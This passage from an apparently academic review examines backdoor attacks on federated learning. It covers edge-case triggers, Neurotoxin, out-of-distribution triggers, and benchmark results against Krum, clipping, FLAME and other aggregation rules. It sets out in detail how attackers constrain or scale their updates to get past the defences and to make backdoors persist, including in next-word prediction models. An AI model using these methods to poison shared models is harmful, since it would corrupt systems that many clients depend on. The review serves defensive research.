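Sun and colleagues made the attacker's task harder in one respect by letting honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the trigger images, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reserved for the attacker. Their dataset was EMNIST, which records who wrote each digit. The attacker picked a group of writers, 30 in the main experiments, and labelled their sevens as ones, about 300 images in all. The attack did not need to change how the model classified other people's sevens. The trigger is therefore a feature of the natural input, like a car's colour, although nobody could say exactly what the 30 writers' sevens have in common. The attack grew harder as the number of writers rose from 10 to 50.

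Here, clipping updates to a maximum norm of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy when one malicious client took part in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. After averaging over 30 clients, a bound of 3 lets a single attacker move the global model by only 0.1. A bound of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little Gaussian noise helped contain the attack.

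*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and obtained an ASR of about 88% after 300 rounds without a defence, compared with 16% with a clipping bound of 5 and added noise. Clipping alone was less effective in its text experiments, where the ASR on three Reddit tasks remained between 60% and 70% with a bound of 10.

In 2019, when the known attacks relied on scaled-up updates, Sun and colleagues reasonably concluded that clipping considerably limits them. They did not test Krum or the median, so their experiments do not show how rules that compare clients with one another would perform against a handwriting trigger.

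### Aeroplanes, old digits and a film director

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper asked whether one can really backdoor federated learning. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, answered that one can, provided that the attacker chooses sufficiently rare inputs. They define a $p$-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which every input $x$ satisfies

$$P_X(x)\le p$$

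for a small positive $p$, where $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs. The labels may be anything. They exclude $p=0$, meaning inputs from outside the distribution altogether, because such inputs are easier to detect.

Wang and colleagues collected five sets by hand:

- photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled "truck";
- sevens from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, labelled "1";
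- photographs of people in certain ethnic dress, with an irrelevant label;
- positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled "negative";
- prompts about Athens, completed with a disparaging word.

None of these examples occur in the datasets used for the main tasks. CIFAR-10, for instance, has aeroplanes, but none in Southwest's colours. An attacker can check how rare a candidate is by running clean inputs through the network, fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the activations in the penultimate layer, and computing how probable the candidate is under that mixture. By this measure the Swedish digits were far less probable than those in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

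Part of the case for rare inputs is mathematical. Consider one layer with weights $W$, and let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the activations entering it for a poisoned input and a clean one. Suppose that adding a small perturbation $\varepsilon_i$ to $x_i$ would make the network give the wrong answer. To get the same wrong answer without perturbing the input, the attacker can look for a change $\Delta$ in the weights such that $\Delta x_i=W\varepsilon_i$. The change must leave clean inputs alone, so $\Delta x_j=0$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

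$$\Delta(x_i-x_j)=W\varepsilon_i\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\lVert\Delta\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert W\varepsilon_i\rVert}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}$$

If the network represents the poisoned input almost exactly as it represents some clean input, the denominator is small and the attacker has to change the weights a lot. Inputs far from the clean data permit a smaller change, which Wang and colleagues regard as an indirect justification for edge cases. The argument is idealised, because it assumes that the attacker alters a single layer and that the layer's output stays exactly the same on every clean example. It is still relevant to natural triggers, which may lie close to the clean data.

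The attacks came in three versions. In the simplest, a malicious client trains normally on a mixture of edge cases and clean data. In the second, the client uses projected gradient descent, periodically pulling its model back to within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the global model so that its update is never suspiciously large. The third also scales the update, as in model replacement, but keeps the result within the same distance. All three worked well when more than half of the malicious client's examples were edge cases, but training only on edge cases worked badly.

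Wang and colleagues tested the attacks against clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, RFA (a rule that takes a geometric median of the clients' models) and a small amount of added noise. A malicious client took part once every ten rounds. With the Southwest planes, both constrained versions got past every defence once the attacker had carefully tuned the permitted distance. Krum helped the attacker, because when it selected the malicious update it discarded all the honest ones. Simple data poisoning got past clipping and RFA but mostly failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because its updates were too large. With the Lanthimos tweets, data poisoning also got past Multi-Krum and failed only against Krum, which is stricter.

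All these trials used the same photographs and false labels. Whether the attack succeeded against Krum depended on how the attacker constructed the update, so a failed attack with a natural trigger is weak evidence that the trigger caused the failure.

When Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients the edge cases with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks, but it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples. They also shared the Southwest planes among the attacker and ten honest clients, and Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. In another trial, Krum rejected an honest client that held 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes, and the global model then classified those planes poorly. Krum seems to have rejected clients because their data was unusual, whether or not they were honest.

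### Shared patterns and longer-lasting backdoors

Meanwhile, research on patches turned to dividing the pattern among several attackers. In the distributed backdoor attack of Xie and colleagues (2020), a trigger $G$ consists of pieces $g_1,\dots,g_k$, and malicious client $m_i$ poisons its data with $g_i$ only. No client trains on the complete pattern, yet the global model learns to respond to it. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, notes that "distributed" refers to how the attackers divide their work, not to the layout of the network. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes the triggers in the 2020 attack as coloured rectangles near the corners of the image, similar to those in *BadNets*, and adds that the malicious clients scaled up their updates.

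Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, refined the division by letting the attackers train on more combinations of the pieces, so that the global model would learn a more complete pattern. On German road signs, 120 rounds after the attack had ended, their attack success rate was more than 50% higher than the baseline's. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) also used patches, combining *BadNets*-style pixel patterns with model replacement to test its defence.

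Durability was also the aim of Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, but they used no patches in their ten main tasks. Their method changes the update and works with any trigger. The attacker downloads the combined gradient of the previous round, finds the $k$% of parameters with the largest values, and keeps its own gradient at zero for those parameters:

$$\hat g_j=0\quad\text{for every } j\in \mathrm{top}_k(g)$$

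Honest clients concentrate their changes on a small number of parameters, so Neurotoxin stores its backdoor in the others, where it is less likely to disappear when the attacker leaves. In next-word prediction, the success rate of an ordinary attack fell below 50% after 11 rounds without the attacker, compared with 67 rounds for Neurotoxin.

For text, Zhang and colleagues used phrases made of common words as triggers, such as "I watched this 3d movie last weekend" in film reviews. For four image tasks, they used the edge cases of Wang and colleagues, the Southwest planes and the Swedish digits. For the other two image tasks, they relabelled 512 images from one class as another. These images had no distinguishing feature beyond their class, so they hardly count as triggers by the definition used for other attacks.

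In every experiment in *Neurotoxin*, the server clipped updates at the tightest bound that did not disturb training. The paper therefore adds to the evidence that backdoors triggered by natural inputs can survive clipping. It provides little evidence about triggers such as sunglasses, which a person can put on or take off without changing class.

### Handwritten digits in a classifier of animals and vehicles

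Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, studied the case that Wang and colleagues had excluded. Their trigger is an entire input from outside the model's domain. Each malicious client replaces a share of its data, typically 30%, with such inputs and gives them all the target label. Xu and colleagues argue that earlier attacks require altering the target object, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign, whereas out-of-domain objects such as trees and house numbers are already present beside the road. However, the green cars used as triggers in earlier work did not need altering either.

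The experiment comparing two versions of the attack used CIFAR-10 as the main task and MNIST's handwritten digits as the foreign inputs. As Wang and colleagues would have expected, the plain version's attack success rate stayed low. FLAME, which compares the directions of updates, and Multi-Krum, which compares distances, both identified most malicious clients.

Xu and colleagues then adapted the update. Each malicious client first trains honestly on its clean data to obtain a reference model $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It then trains on its poisoned dataset $D'$ with two penalties for departing from that reference:

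$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L(\theta;D')+\lambda_m\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda_d\left(1-\frac{\langle\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2\,\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert_2}\right)$$

The first penalty limits the distance between the two models, and the second limits the angle between them. Together they raised the ASR to nearly 100% against both defences, with the same digits as before. As with the Southwest planes, whether the same trigger succeeded depended on the update.

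The attack differs from a usual backdoor because a classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct answer for a handwritten digit, so the attacker only chooses which wrong answer it gives. That could still be dangerous if a car's model mistook a house number for a road sign, but the experiments with digits do not test such a scene. Xu and colleagues also found that a server can detect the attack. Foreign inputs shift the running means and variances stored in a network's batch-normalisation layers, and the server can find malicious clients by clustering all clients on those values from the first such layer.

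### The tests side by side

The table lists trials rather than papers because several papers report tests of different triggers against different rules. "Constrained" means the attacker limited how far its update deviated.

| Work | Trigger | Data | Server's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Car colour, stripe or background | CIFAR-10 | Averaging | ASR of almost 100% after one malicious round |
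| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Pixel pattern | CIFAR-10 | Averaging | Model replacement works; data poisoning fails |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Sentence openings | Reddit | Krum | Krum very likely to choose the malicious update |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Sentence openings | Reddit | Clipping with noise | Works for some sentences with 5% malicious clients |
| Sun and colleagues | Sevens by chosen writers | EMNIST | Clipping, with and without noise | Tight clipping stops the attack; noise helps a looser bound |
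| *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* | Repeats Sun and colleagues' attack | EMNIST | Clipping with noise | ASR of 16%, against 88% undefended |
| Wang and colleagues | Southwest planes | CIFAR-10 | Clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, RFA, noise | Constrained attacks pass all; data poisoning mostly fails against Krum and Multi-Krum |
| Wang and colleagues | Tweets about a director | Sentiment140 | The same five | Constrained attacks pass all; data poisoning fails against Krum |
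| Zhang and colleagues | Trigger sentences | Reddit | Clipping | ASR above 50% for 67 rounds after the attack |
| Xu and colleagues | Handwritten digits as whole inputs | CIFAR-10 | FLAME, Multi-Krum | Both catch the plain attack; constrained attack nearly 100% |
| Herath and colleagues | Sunglasses edited onto faces; cap symbol above stop signs | Celebrity portraits; German road signs | FedAvg, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, FLAME, FilterFL | High ASR with clean accuracy preserved |

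These results can't be ranked against each other because the studies differ in the number of attackers, the length of the attack and the measure of success. Some results may also look worse under the same conditions, because Dao and colleagues report that popular attacks and defences performed less well in their benchmark than earlier papers had claimed.

Some natural triggers have nevertheless been tested against robust aggregation. Researchers tested existing-feature triggers against Krum and clipping in 2018, in text but not in images, and handwriting against clipping in 2019. By 2020, they had tested edge cases against a wider range of rules than either of these. Added attributes first appear in the table in 2026, with Herath and colleagues, whose trials are the only ones listed that use the trimmed mean or FilterFL.

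None of the listed trials used a physical object placed in front of a camera as the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed a special hat or pair of glasses in 2018 but tested neither. Wang and colleagues' images of people in ethnic dress probably come closest, since they show real clothes on real people, but the team tested the five defences on the planes, the digits and the tweets.

Surveys can make the literature look larger than it is. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) divides backdoors into numerical and physical ones, and its physical examples include DPatch, which targets object detection, and an attack on a convolutional network. It defines a physical trigger as one that appears to be real, so sunglasses added with editing software would also count. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in the same year that existing surveys had not discussed whether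 backdoor attacks apply in the physical world.

The evidence that physical triggers have rarely been tested against robust aggregation is mainly Herath and colleagues' own assessment of the field, which does not show that nobody has tried. *A Physical Backdoor Attack against Practical Federated Learning*, which Li, Lu, Luo and Zhu presented in 2025 at CSCWD, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, may be a direct exception. Its title alone does not show whether the triggers were photographed objects or whether the server used a robust rule. Other exceptions may exist in federated driving, face recognition, audio or radio sensing, where physical triggers would be a natural choice and which the table does not cover.

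## Does the kind of trigger matter to a server that sees only model updates?

The kind of trigger can affect an aggregation rule that uses only model updates only by changing those updates. If one malicious client trained on portraits with a square of pixels in the corner, another trained on portraits with sunglasses, and both returned the same update, the rule would have to treat them alike. Their updates would almost always differ, though, because a model has to change in different ways to learn each trigger. How much the kind of trigger matters in practice depends on how much of that difference shows up in the update.

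### One malicious update among six

Take a model with a single parameter, so that each update is one number. Five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. A sixth client is malicious and sends either 3.0 or 1.15. For Krum, $n=6$ and $f=1$, so each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2=3$ nearest neighbours. If the malicious update is 3.0, its score is

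$$(3.0-1.2)^2+(3.0-1.1)^2+(3.0-1.0)^2=3.24+3.61+4.00=10.85$$

If it is 1.15, its score is

$$(1.15-1.1)^2+(1.15-1.2)^2+(1.15-1.0)^2=0.0025+0.0025+0.0225=0.0275$$

The same calculation for every client gives these scores:

| Update | Krum score if the malicious update is 3.0 | Krum score if the malicious update is 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.0425 |
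| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.0225 |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.0525 |
| Malicious | 10.85 | 0.0275 |

The server's result depends on the aggregation rule. In this example, the trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values, and Multi-Krum drops the update with the highest score.

| Rule | Result with 3.0 | Result with 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.333 | 1.025 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.05 | 1.0375 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 1.1 |
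| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 1.07 |

At 3.0, the malicious update is the obvious outlier, so Multi-Krum drops it and recovers the honest mean exactly. At 1.15, it has the second-lowest score of the six updates, and Multi-Krum drops the honest 0.8 instead. The result, 1.07, is further from the honest mean than a plain average of all six would be, because the malicious update now makes up a fifth of the average rather than a sixth, and the 0.8 is no longer there to offset it.

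This calculation doesn't use the images, so a patch trigger and a sunglasses trigger would do equally well at 1.15 and equally badly at 3.0. But the example assumes that an update of 1.15 can carry a backdoor, which might depend on the trigger.

Dao and colleagues provide some experimental support for the view that the update matters more than the trigger. They used the same fixed patch to backdoor a CIFAR-10 model in two ways. In the long attack, malicious clients sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. In the single-round attack, all the malicious clients took part in one round and scaled their updates up. The ASR for the long and single-round attacks was 5.1% and 75.8% under Krum, 82.6% and 0.8% under the trimmed mean, and 48.9% and 0.0% under norm clipping. Krum therefore went from the most effective of the three defences to the least effective, although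 the trigger was the same. Dao and colleagues think the single-round attack succeeded against Krum because the scaled updates were close to one another, which gave them low scores even though they were far from the honest ones.

The argument about update vectors does not apply to every defence. FilterFL, for instance, relies partly on synthetic examples, so the trigger's appearance could affect it more directly.

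### Three routes from the trigger to the update

One way to describe the trigger's influence is as a distance. Let $\bar\Delta_H$ be the mean of the honest updates and $a$ the ASR that the attacker wants. For a trigger $\tau$, the least conspicuous update that does the job lies at a distance

$$d(\tau)=\min_{\Delta}\big\{\lVert\Delta-\bar\Delta_H\rVert\;:\;\mathrm{ASR}_\tau(w_t+\Delta)\ge a\big\}$$

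from the honest mean, if the attacker also keeps clean accuracy high. The trigger does not appear in Krum's formula, but it does appear in this one. If $d(\tau)$ is small compared with the spread of the honest updates, the attacker can send the equivalent of 1.15. If it is large, the attacker has to risk something closer to 3.0 or spread the work over many rounds. Three properties of a trigger should affect this distance.

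**Overlap with features the model already uses.** *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides what a malicious client has to teach the model into two parts. The convolutional layers must extract features of the trigger, and the fully connected layers must link those features to the target class, a link the paper calls the backdoor routing. *FTA* argues that a fixed pattern requires both new features and a new routing, so some weights change by an unusual amount, which a clustering defence such as FLAME can easily detect. The paper groups semantic triggers and edge cases with patches.

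Their own attack trains a generator $g_\xi$ that adds a different small perturbation to each image:

$$T(x)=x+g_\xi(x),\qquad \lVert g_\xi(x)\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

The generator learns perturbations that make the network represent the altered image much as it represents the target class, so the model can reuse its existing mapping from that representation to the class label. Qiao and colleagues report an ASR above 98% against eight defences, although a high ASR alone does not show that the updates were inconspicuous. Their claim that the last fully connected layer holds 62% of ResNet-18's parameters also looks wrong, since in the standard network it has about half a million of nearly 12 million. An unusual change in that layer would have to be large to affect a distance computed over the whole update vector.

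Sunglasses probably fall between a patch and an optimised trigger. A network trained on photographs of faces is likely to have features for sunglasses already, as the overlapping neuron activations in Wenger and colleagues' models suggest, but not a link from those features to blond hair. The attacker would then only have to train that link. A trigger that looks natural to a person can still produce a conspicuous update, however. Qiao and colleagues point out that some centralised attacks make the poisoned image resemble the original, both to the eye and inside the network. They argue that, for an inconspicuous update, it should resemble the *target class* inside the network.

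Resemblance to clean images can work against the attacker. Wang and colleagues' bound on the change to a layer rises as the layer's output has to move further and as the poisoned input gets closer to a clean one. An optimised trigger shortens the move because its perturbation already takes the image most of the way towards the target class. A photo of a grey-haired man in sunglasses still shows grey hair, so the output has a long way to move, and the network may represent the photo much as it would without the sunglasses. By this reasoning, sunglasses could require a larger change to the model than an image unlike anything in the clean data.

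**Honest clients with the same feature.** Hardly any honest client will have photographs containing the attacker's patch, but many may have photographs of people in sunglasses, with correct labels. Suppose that a two-class model cannot tell $m$ poisoned examples from $h$ honest ones except by their labels, and let $p$ be the probability that it gives to the target class. The cross-entropy loss on these examples is

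$$-m\log p-h\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=m/(m+h)$. With 300 poisoned examples and 100 honest ones, the model settles at 75% and gives the attacker's label. With 300 poisoned examples and 600 honest ones, it settles at 33% and gives the true one. A real model can also use the person's hair, and a server combines updates instead of pooling examples, so these numbers are only a guide to the direction of the effect. That direction agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that their attack weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled edge cases.

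The same honest photographs could in principle help the attacker hide, because a malicious change to the parameters that respond to sunglasses is less unusual if honest clients change them too. Wang and colleagues' trial with shared photographs does not support this idea, since Krum never selected any of the eleven clients that held Southwest planes, honest or not. But a feature held by eleven clients is still rare, and the result might be different for sunglasses.

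**Variation between images.** A patch has the same pixels in the same place every time, whereas sunglasses change with the face, the angle and the light. Write the gradient from poisoned image $i$ as $\bar g+\eta_i$, where $\bar g$ is the part common to all the poisoned images and the $\eta_i$ are independent, average zero and have an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$. Averaged over $m$ images, the gradient has an expected squared length of

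$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(\bar g+\eta_i)\Big\rVert^2=\lVert\bar g\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The model learns the trigger from the common part, and the rest is noise that lengthens the update without strengthening the backdoor. A more variable trigger has a larger $\sigma^2$, so a client needs more poisoned images to average the noise away. Herath and colleagues likewise expect natural triggers to be more sensitive than patches to pose, lighting and cropping.

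Variation in the trigger also makes malicious clients' updates less similar to each other. This may hurt the attack under Krum, which favours updates that have close neighbours, but it could help against FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar.

### Five triggers under eight rules

BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, comes closest to changing the trigger while keeping the rest of the attack the same. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, published in July 2025. They have since revised and retitled it for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so some figures may have changed.

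The CIFAR-10 experiments use a ResNet-18 and 100 clients, and the server selects ten per round. The experiments on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, use a much smaller network and 3,550 clients, with 30 selected per round. The attacker controls 10% of the clients, so on average one malicious client takes part per round on CIFAR-10 and three on FEMNIST. The attack begins once the global model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without the attacker. A malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 images in a batch. By the formula for pooled data, the poisoned share is about 3%, well below the 15% to 25% that Wenger and colleagues needed for objects on faces.

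Before each attack, Dao and colleagues trained the model further under the server's rule without an attacker (300 rounds for CIFAR-10). A robust rule changes how the model learns, and they wanted the attack to start from a model already trained under it.

The fixed patch measures 5×5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 4×4 on FEMNIST. The distributed version divides a pattern with the same number of pixels among the malicious clients. A3FL's trigger is the same size as the patch, but the attacker optimises its pixel values. A pattern that works on a malicious client's own model may fail on the global one, so the attacker looks for a pattern that would still work after further training meant to remove it. In IBA, the attacker trains a generator to produce adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a model give the wrong answer. In the original version of IBA, the attacker also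 chooses which neurons to poison so that the backdoor lasts longer.

Each cell gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, first on CIFAR-10 and then on FEMNIST. RFA is the geometric-median rule that Wang and colleagues also tested, and RLR (robust learning rate) is meant to reverse the direction of malicious changes.

| Server's rule | Fixed patch | Distributed patch | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA |
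|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 / 65.2 | 37.8 / 0.2 | 46.6 / 91.6 | 96.9 / 60.1 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
| Median | 59.5 / 26.4 | 16.2 / 0.2 | 50.7 / 88.5 | 98.9 / 53.7 | 100.0 / 99.8 |
| RFA | 81.0 / 99.4 | 61.6 / 0.1 | 54.0 / 96.5 | 99.4 / 98.6 | 100.0 / 99.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 / 85.6 | 42.3 / 0.1 | 57.3 / 93.0 | 100.0 / 86.2 | 100.0 / 99.9 |
| Krum | 5.1 / 0.2 | 1.8 / 0.1 | 32.5 / 96.5 | 31.9 / 3.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
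| FoolsGold | 86.5 / 98.3 | 22.6 / 0.1 | 14.5 / 95.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 | 100.0 / 99.8 |
| RLR | 11.3 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0.3 | 2.8 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 0.2 | 60.8 / 73.9 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 / 66.9 | 9.5 / 0.2 | 46.8 / 93.8 | 90.0 / 64.7 | 100.0 / 98.0 |

Under Krum, the ASR on CIFAR-10 ranges from 1.8% to 100% depending on the trigger. A3FL's trigger is the same size as the fixed patch, which makes the two especially useful to compare. On CIFAR-10, optimising the pixel values raised the ASR from 58.2% to 96.9% under averaging and from 5.1% to 31.9% under Krum. On FEMNIST, A3FL did slightly worse than the fixed patch under averaging, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the small greyscale images leaving less room for optimisation.

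IBA's ASR of 100% on both datasets under Krum does not by itself show that its updates got past the filter. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations reached an ASR of up to 60% before any malicious client had poisoned its model, so much of the ASR did not depend on the updates that Krum is supposed to remove. A second experiment on CIFAR-10 gives clearer evidence, because Dao and colleagues also recorded how many malicious updates each filter caught. They told Multi-Krum how many malicious updates each round contained, and it removed that many updates.

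| Trigger | Malicious updates caught by Multi-Krum | ASR under Multi-Krum | Malicious updates caught by FLAME | ASR under FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 83.0% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 84.2% |
| Distributed patch | 83.7% | 3.4% | 35.6% | 49.6% |
| Edge cases | 83.5% | 35.4% | 7.0% | 58.0% |
| A3FL | 84.5% | 60.5% | 10.3% | 99.6% |
| IBA | 81.8% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 100.0% |

Multi-Krum caught between 81.8% and 84.5% of the malicious updates for all five triggers, yet the attack success rate ranged from 3.4% to 100%. The kind of trigger hardly affected how easily Multi-Krum detected the updates, but it did affect how well the attack worked with the few that got through, or with none. Dao and colleagues write that the detection rates of all the filters fall to near-random or ineffective levels for A3FL and IBA, but their own figures for Multi-Krum contradict this.

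The FLAME results count against Qiao and colleagues' claim that clustering easily detects updates from fixed patterns. FLAME caught only 11.5% of the fixed patch's updates, about the same share as for IBA. It caught more of the distributed patch's updates, 35.6%, so the kind of trigger can affect detection under a rule that compares the directions of updates.

Norm clipping left the ASR close to its level under averaging for every trigger except the distributed patch on CIFAR-10, so most of these updates probably did not stand out for their length. The median and the trimmed mean also did little to reduce the ASR. Dao and colleagues explain that with so little poisoned data, the malicious updates differ only subtly from the global model. This seems at odds with Multi-Krum catching more than 80% of them. A likely explanation is that the deviations are too small to count as extreme in any one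 parameter but add up to an unusual distance over millions of parameters.

The distributed patch offers indirect evidence about the effect of variation in the trigger. Even under plain averaging, its ASR was lower than that of the undivided patch, at 37.8% against 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% against 65.2% on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues attribute this to malicious clients participating in different rounds, so that their updates, each trained on a different fragment, no longer reinforce one another consistently. Sunglasses that vary between photographs might cause a milder form of the same problem, though the analogy is loose because every pair is a complete trigger and a fragment is not.

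None of the five is an added-attribute or physical trigger. The edge cases are the closest to a natural one, but their results under Krum are hard to interpret. On FEMNIST, the edge-case attack had an ASR of 96.5%, compared with 0.2% for the fixed patch. This gap is weaker evidence that a natural input can defeat Krum than it appears, because the two figures measure different tasks. The patch has to redirect ordinary images of many kinds, while an edge-case attack has to mislabel only a narrow group of unusual inputs, some of which a clean model might also misread. Without a clean model's ASR on the same inputs, the comparison exaggerates how much more the edge-case attack achieved.

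### Being out of distribution: easier to filter or harder to forget?

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker gains from a trigger that lies outside the ordinary data. Dao and colleagues believe that edge-case backdoors last longer than patch backdoors because edge cases come from outside the distribution. They suggest that honest clients' data seldom disturb what the model has learned about such inputs, while ordinary training erodes the single memorised association that a fixed pattern depends on. But Herath and colleagues write that patches are "clearly out-of-distribution" and therefore easier to isolate by clustering or comparing distances.

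Part of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for different things. An edge case is an image that is unusual as a whole, whereas a patch is added to an image that may otherwise be ordinary. The claims also concern different stages of an attack. The server filters updates when it receives them, while forgetting happens in later rounds as honest clients continue to train the model, so a backdoor could be both easy to filter and slow to fade.

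Neither claim has firm support. Dao and colleagues measured persistence as the number of rounds after the attack for which the ASR stayed above 50%. By that measure, edge cases outlasted the fixed patch under four of the eight rules on FEMNIST but only two of eight on CIFAR-10. Under averaging on CIFAR-10, the patch lasted 263 rounds and the edge cases none. However, the ASR for edge cases never rose above 50.5% even during that attack, so this result is little evidence of how quickly they fade. Dao and colleagues say the effect depends on the dataset, but their explanation is a conjecture, because they did not vary how unusual the inputs were while holding the rest of the attack fixed.

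Herath and colleagues' main experiments compare two ways of training the malicious client, with the same sunglasses and cap triggers in both, so they can show whether the training method helps but not whether a patch would have been easier to filter. BackFed has a more relevant result, which does not support their claim. Multi-Krum caught 83.0% of the updates from the patch and 83.5% of those from natural edge cases. Sunglasses might still produce less conspicuous updates than either.

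A similar disagreement divides the designers of optimised triggers. Qiao and colleagues want the backdoor to share features with the main task so that the update looks ordinary. According to *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, sharing is a weakness, because honest updates to the main task then dilute the backdoor. The attack in that paper looks for a trigger $T$ that makes the model's output as different as possible from its output on the clean image:

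$$T^*=\arg\max_T\sum_{(x,y)\sim D}d\big(f_\theta(x+T),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and in the image experiments the attacker reduces their cosine similarity. The malicious client recomputes the trigger as the global model changes. Its training also penalises the distance between its model and the global one, so the success of the complete attack cannot be attributed to the trigger alone.

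These two aims partly overlap, since pulling an image towards the target class also moves it away from its own. They still suggest a possible trade-off between avoiding detection and lasting. A backdoor that relies on the same parameters as the main task may be harder to spot when it arrives, but honest training is more likely to overwrite it. A backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change may last longer but be easier to detect, at least with a rule that looks for changes in unusual places. A backdoor triggered by an existing feature, such as a car's colour, would presumably share more parameters with the main task than one triggered by an added patch.

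According to *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), a hand-designed patch works less well on other clients' data because it takes no account of the malicious clients' data. A3FL's large advantage over the fixed patch on CIFAR-10 fits this account, but its lower ASR on FEMNIST under averaging does not. The abstract of *Batman* (CVPR 2026) criticises attacks that try to evade defences through trigger design for not aligning the malicious update well enough with what honest clients have learned.

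BackFed's detection rates appear to be the closest thing so far to a measurement of how updates differ by trigger, but they record only whether a filter caught an update, not its length, its direction or the parameters it changed. Even Herath and colleagues, whose attack uses semantic triggers, write that these alone "are not sufficient" to get past defences reliably, so their attack also shapes the update.

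## Why did federated researchers vary the update more than the trigger?

In their paper on trigger colour, Herath and colleagues write that earlier federated attacks typically focused on "attack persistence, stealth, or optimization" and treated the trigger's appearance as fixed. Qiao and colleagues complained in 2023 that earlier attacks "focus on manipulating parameters". Both teams were introducing work on triggers, so they had a reason to point to a gap, and neither explains how it arose. It probably arose partly from what researchers let the attacker control, what they let the server see, and what they asked an aggregation rule to guarantee.

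### Nobody inspects a client's data

Research on centralised training covers two kinds of attacker. One plants malicious examples in a dataset that someone else will train on, and the other trains the whole model and hands it over. A malicious client partly resembles both.

| | Supplies data to another party | Trains the whole model | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Chen and colleagues' sunglasses | Gu and colleagues' road signs | Bagdasaryan and colleagues' green cars |
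| Control over training | None | Complete | Complete, but only on its own clients |
| Who else can inspect the poisoned examples | The party that trains the model | Nobody | Nobody |
| What happens to the attacker's work | The model learns from it unless the trainer removes it | It is the finished model | The server combines it with honest updates, and may limit or discard it |

Only the client has access to its training data, so a malicious client has little need of the centralised methods for hiding poisoned examples and can attach any label to any image. Nguyen and colleagues observe that federated attacks need not be "clean-label", meaning that the labels need not look right to an inspector. Qiao and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a trigger does not have to look natural in the training data.

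They themselves raise the objection that somebody may look at the input when the finished model gets it wrong, and a coloured square in the picture would suggest sabotage rather than an ordinary mistake. Their attack, FTA, therefore adds a small perturbation meant to escape notice at test time. At the chosen strength, people could not see the perturbation on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small colour photographs, but they easily could on two greyscale datasets with plain backgrounds. Weakening the perturbation made it harder to see but brought the ASR close to zero.

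This concern led researchers to invisible triggers rather than natural ones. An invisible perturbation and a pair of sunglasses might both escape suspicion, but the attacker has to add the perturbation to a digital file. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already explained why that matters, using the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker cannot alter the images from the cars' cameras, and would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards to fool an unmodified model. If the model has a backdoor that responds to the unaltered advertisement, the attacker doesn't need to do anything after training.

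This argument for natural triggers holds even if nobody inspects the training data. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trained the whole network, so nobody else would have seen the poisoned images, but they still tested a Post-it note on a real stop sign. The privacy of client data can explain why federated researchers took little interest in correct labels and hidden triggers, but it does not explain well why they neglected real objects as triggers.

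### Competition over the update

A malicious client controls its own training, so researchers can vary the update it sends as well as the trigger, and averaging gives them a reason to do so. According to Nguyen and colleagues, federated attackers rarely rely on data poisoning alone, because aggregation cancels most of its effect and the rest soon fades from the global model. Their survey compares 16 attacks from 2018 to 2022. Ten use some form of model poisoning, and for five of those the survey lists no data-poisoning technique as a main focus. It lists eight of the 16 as addressing stealth and three as extending durability.

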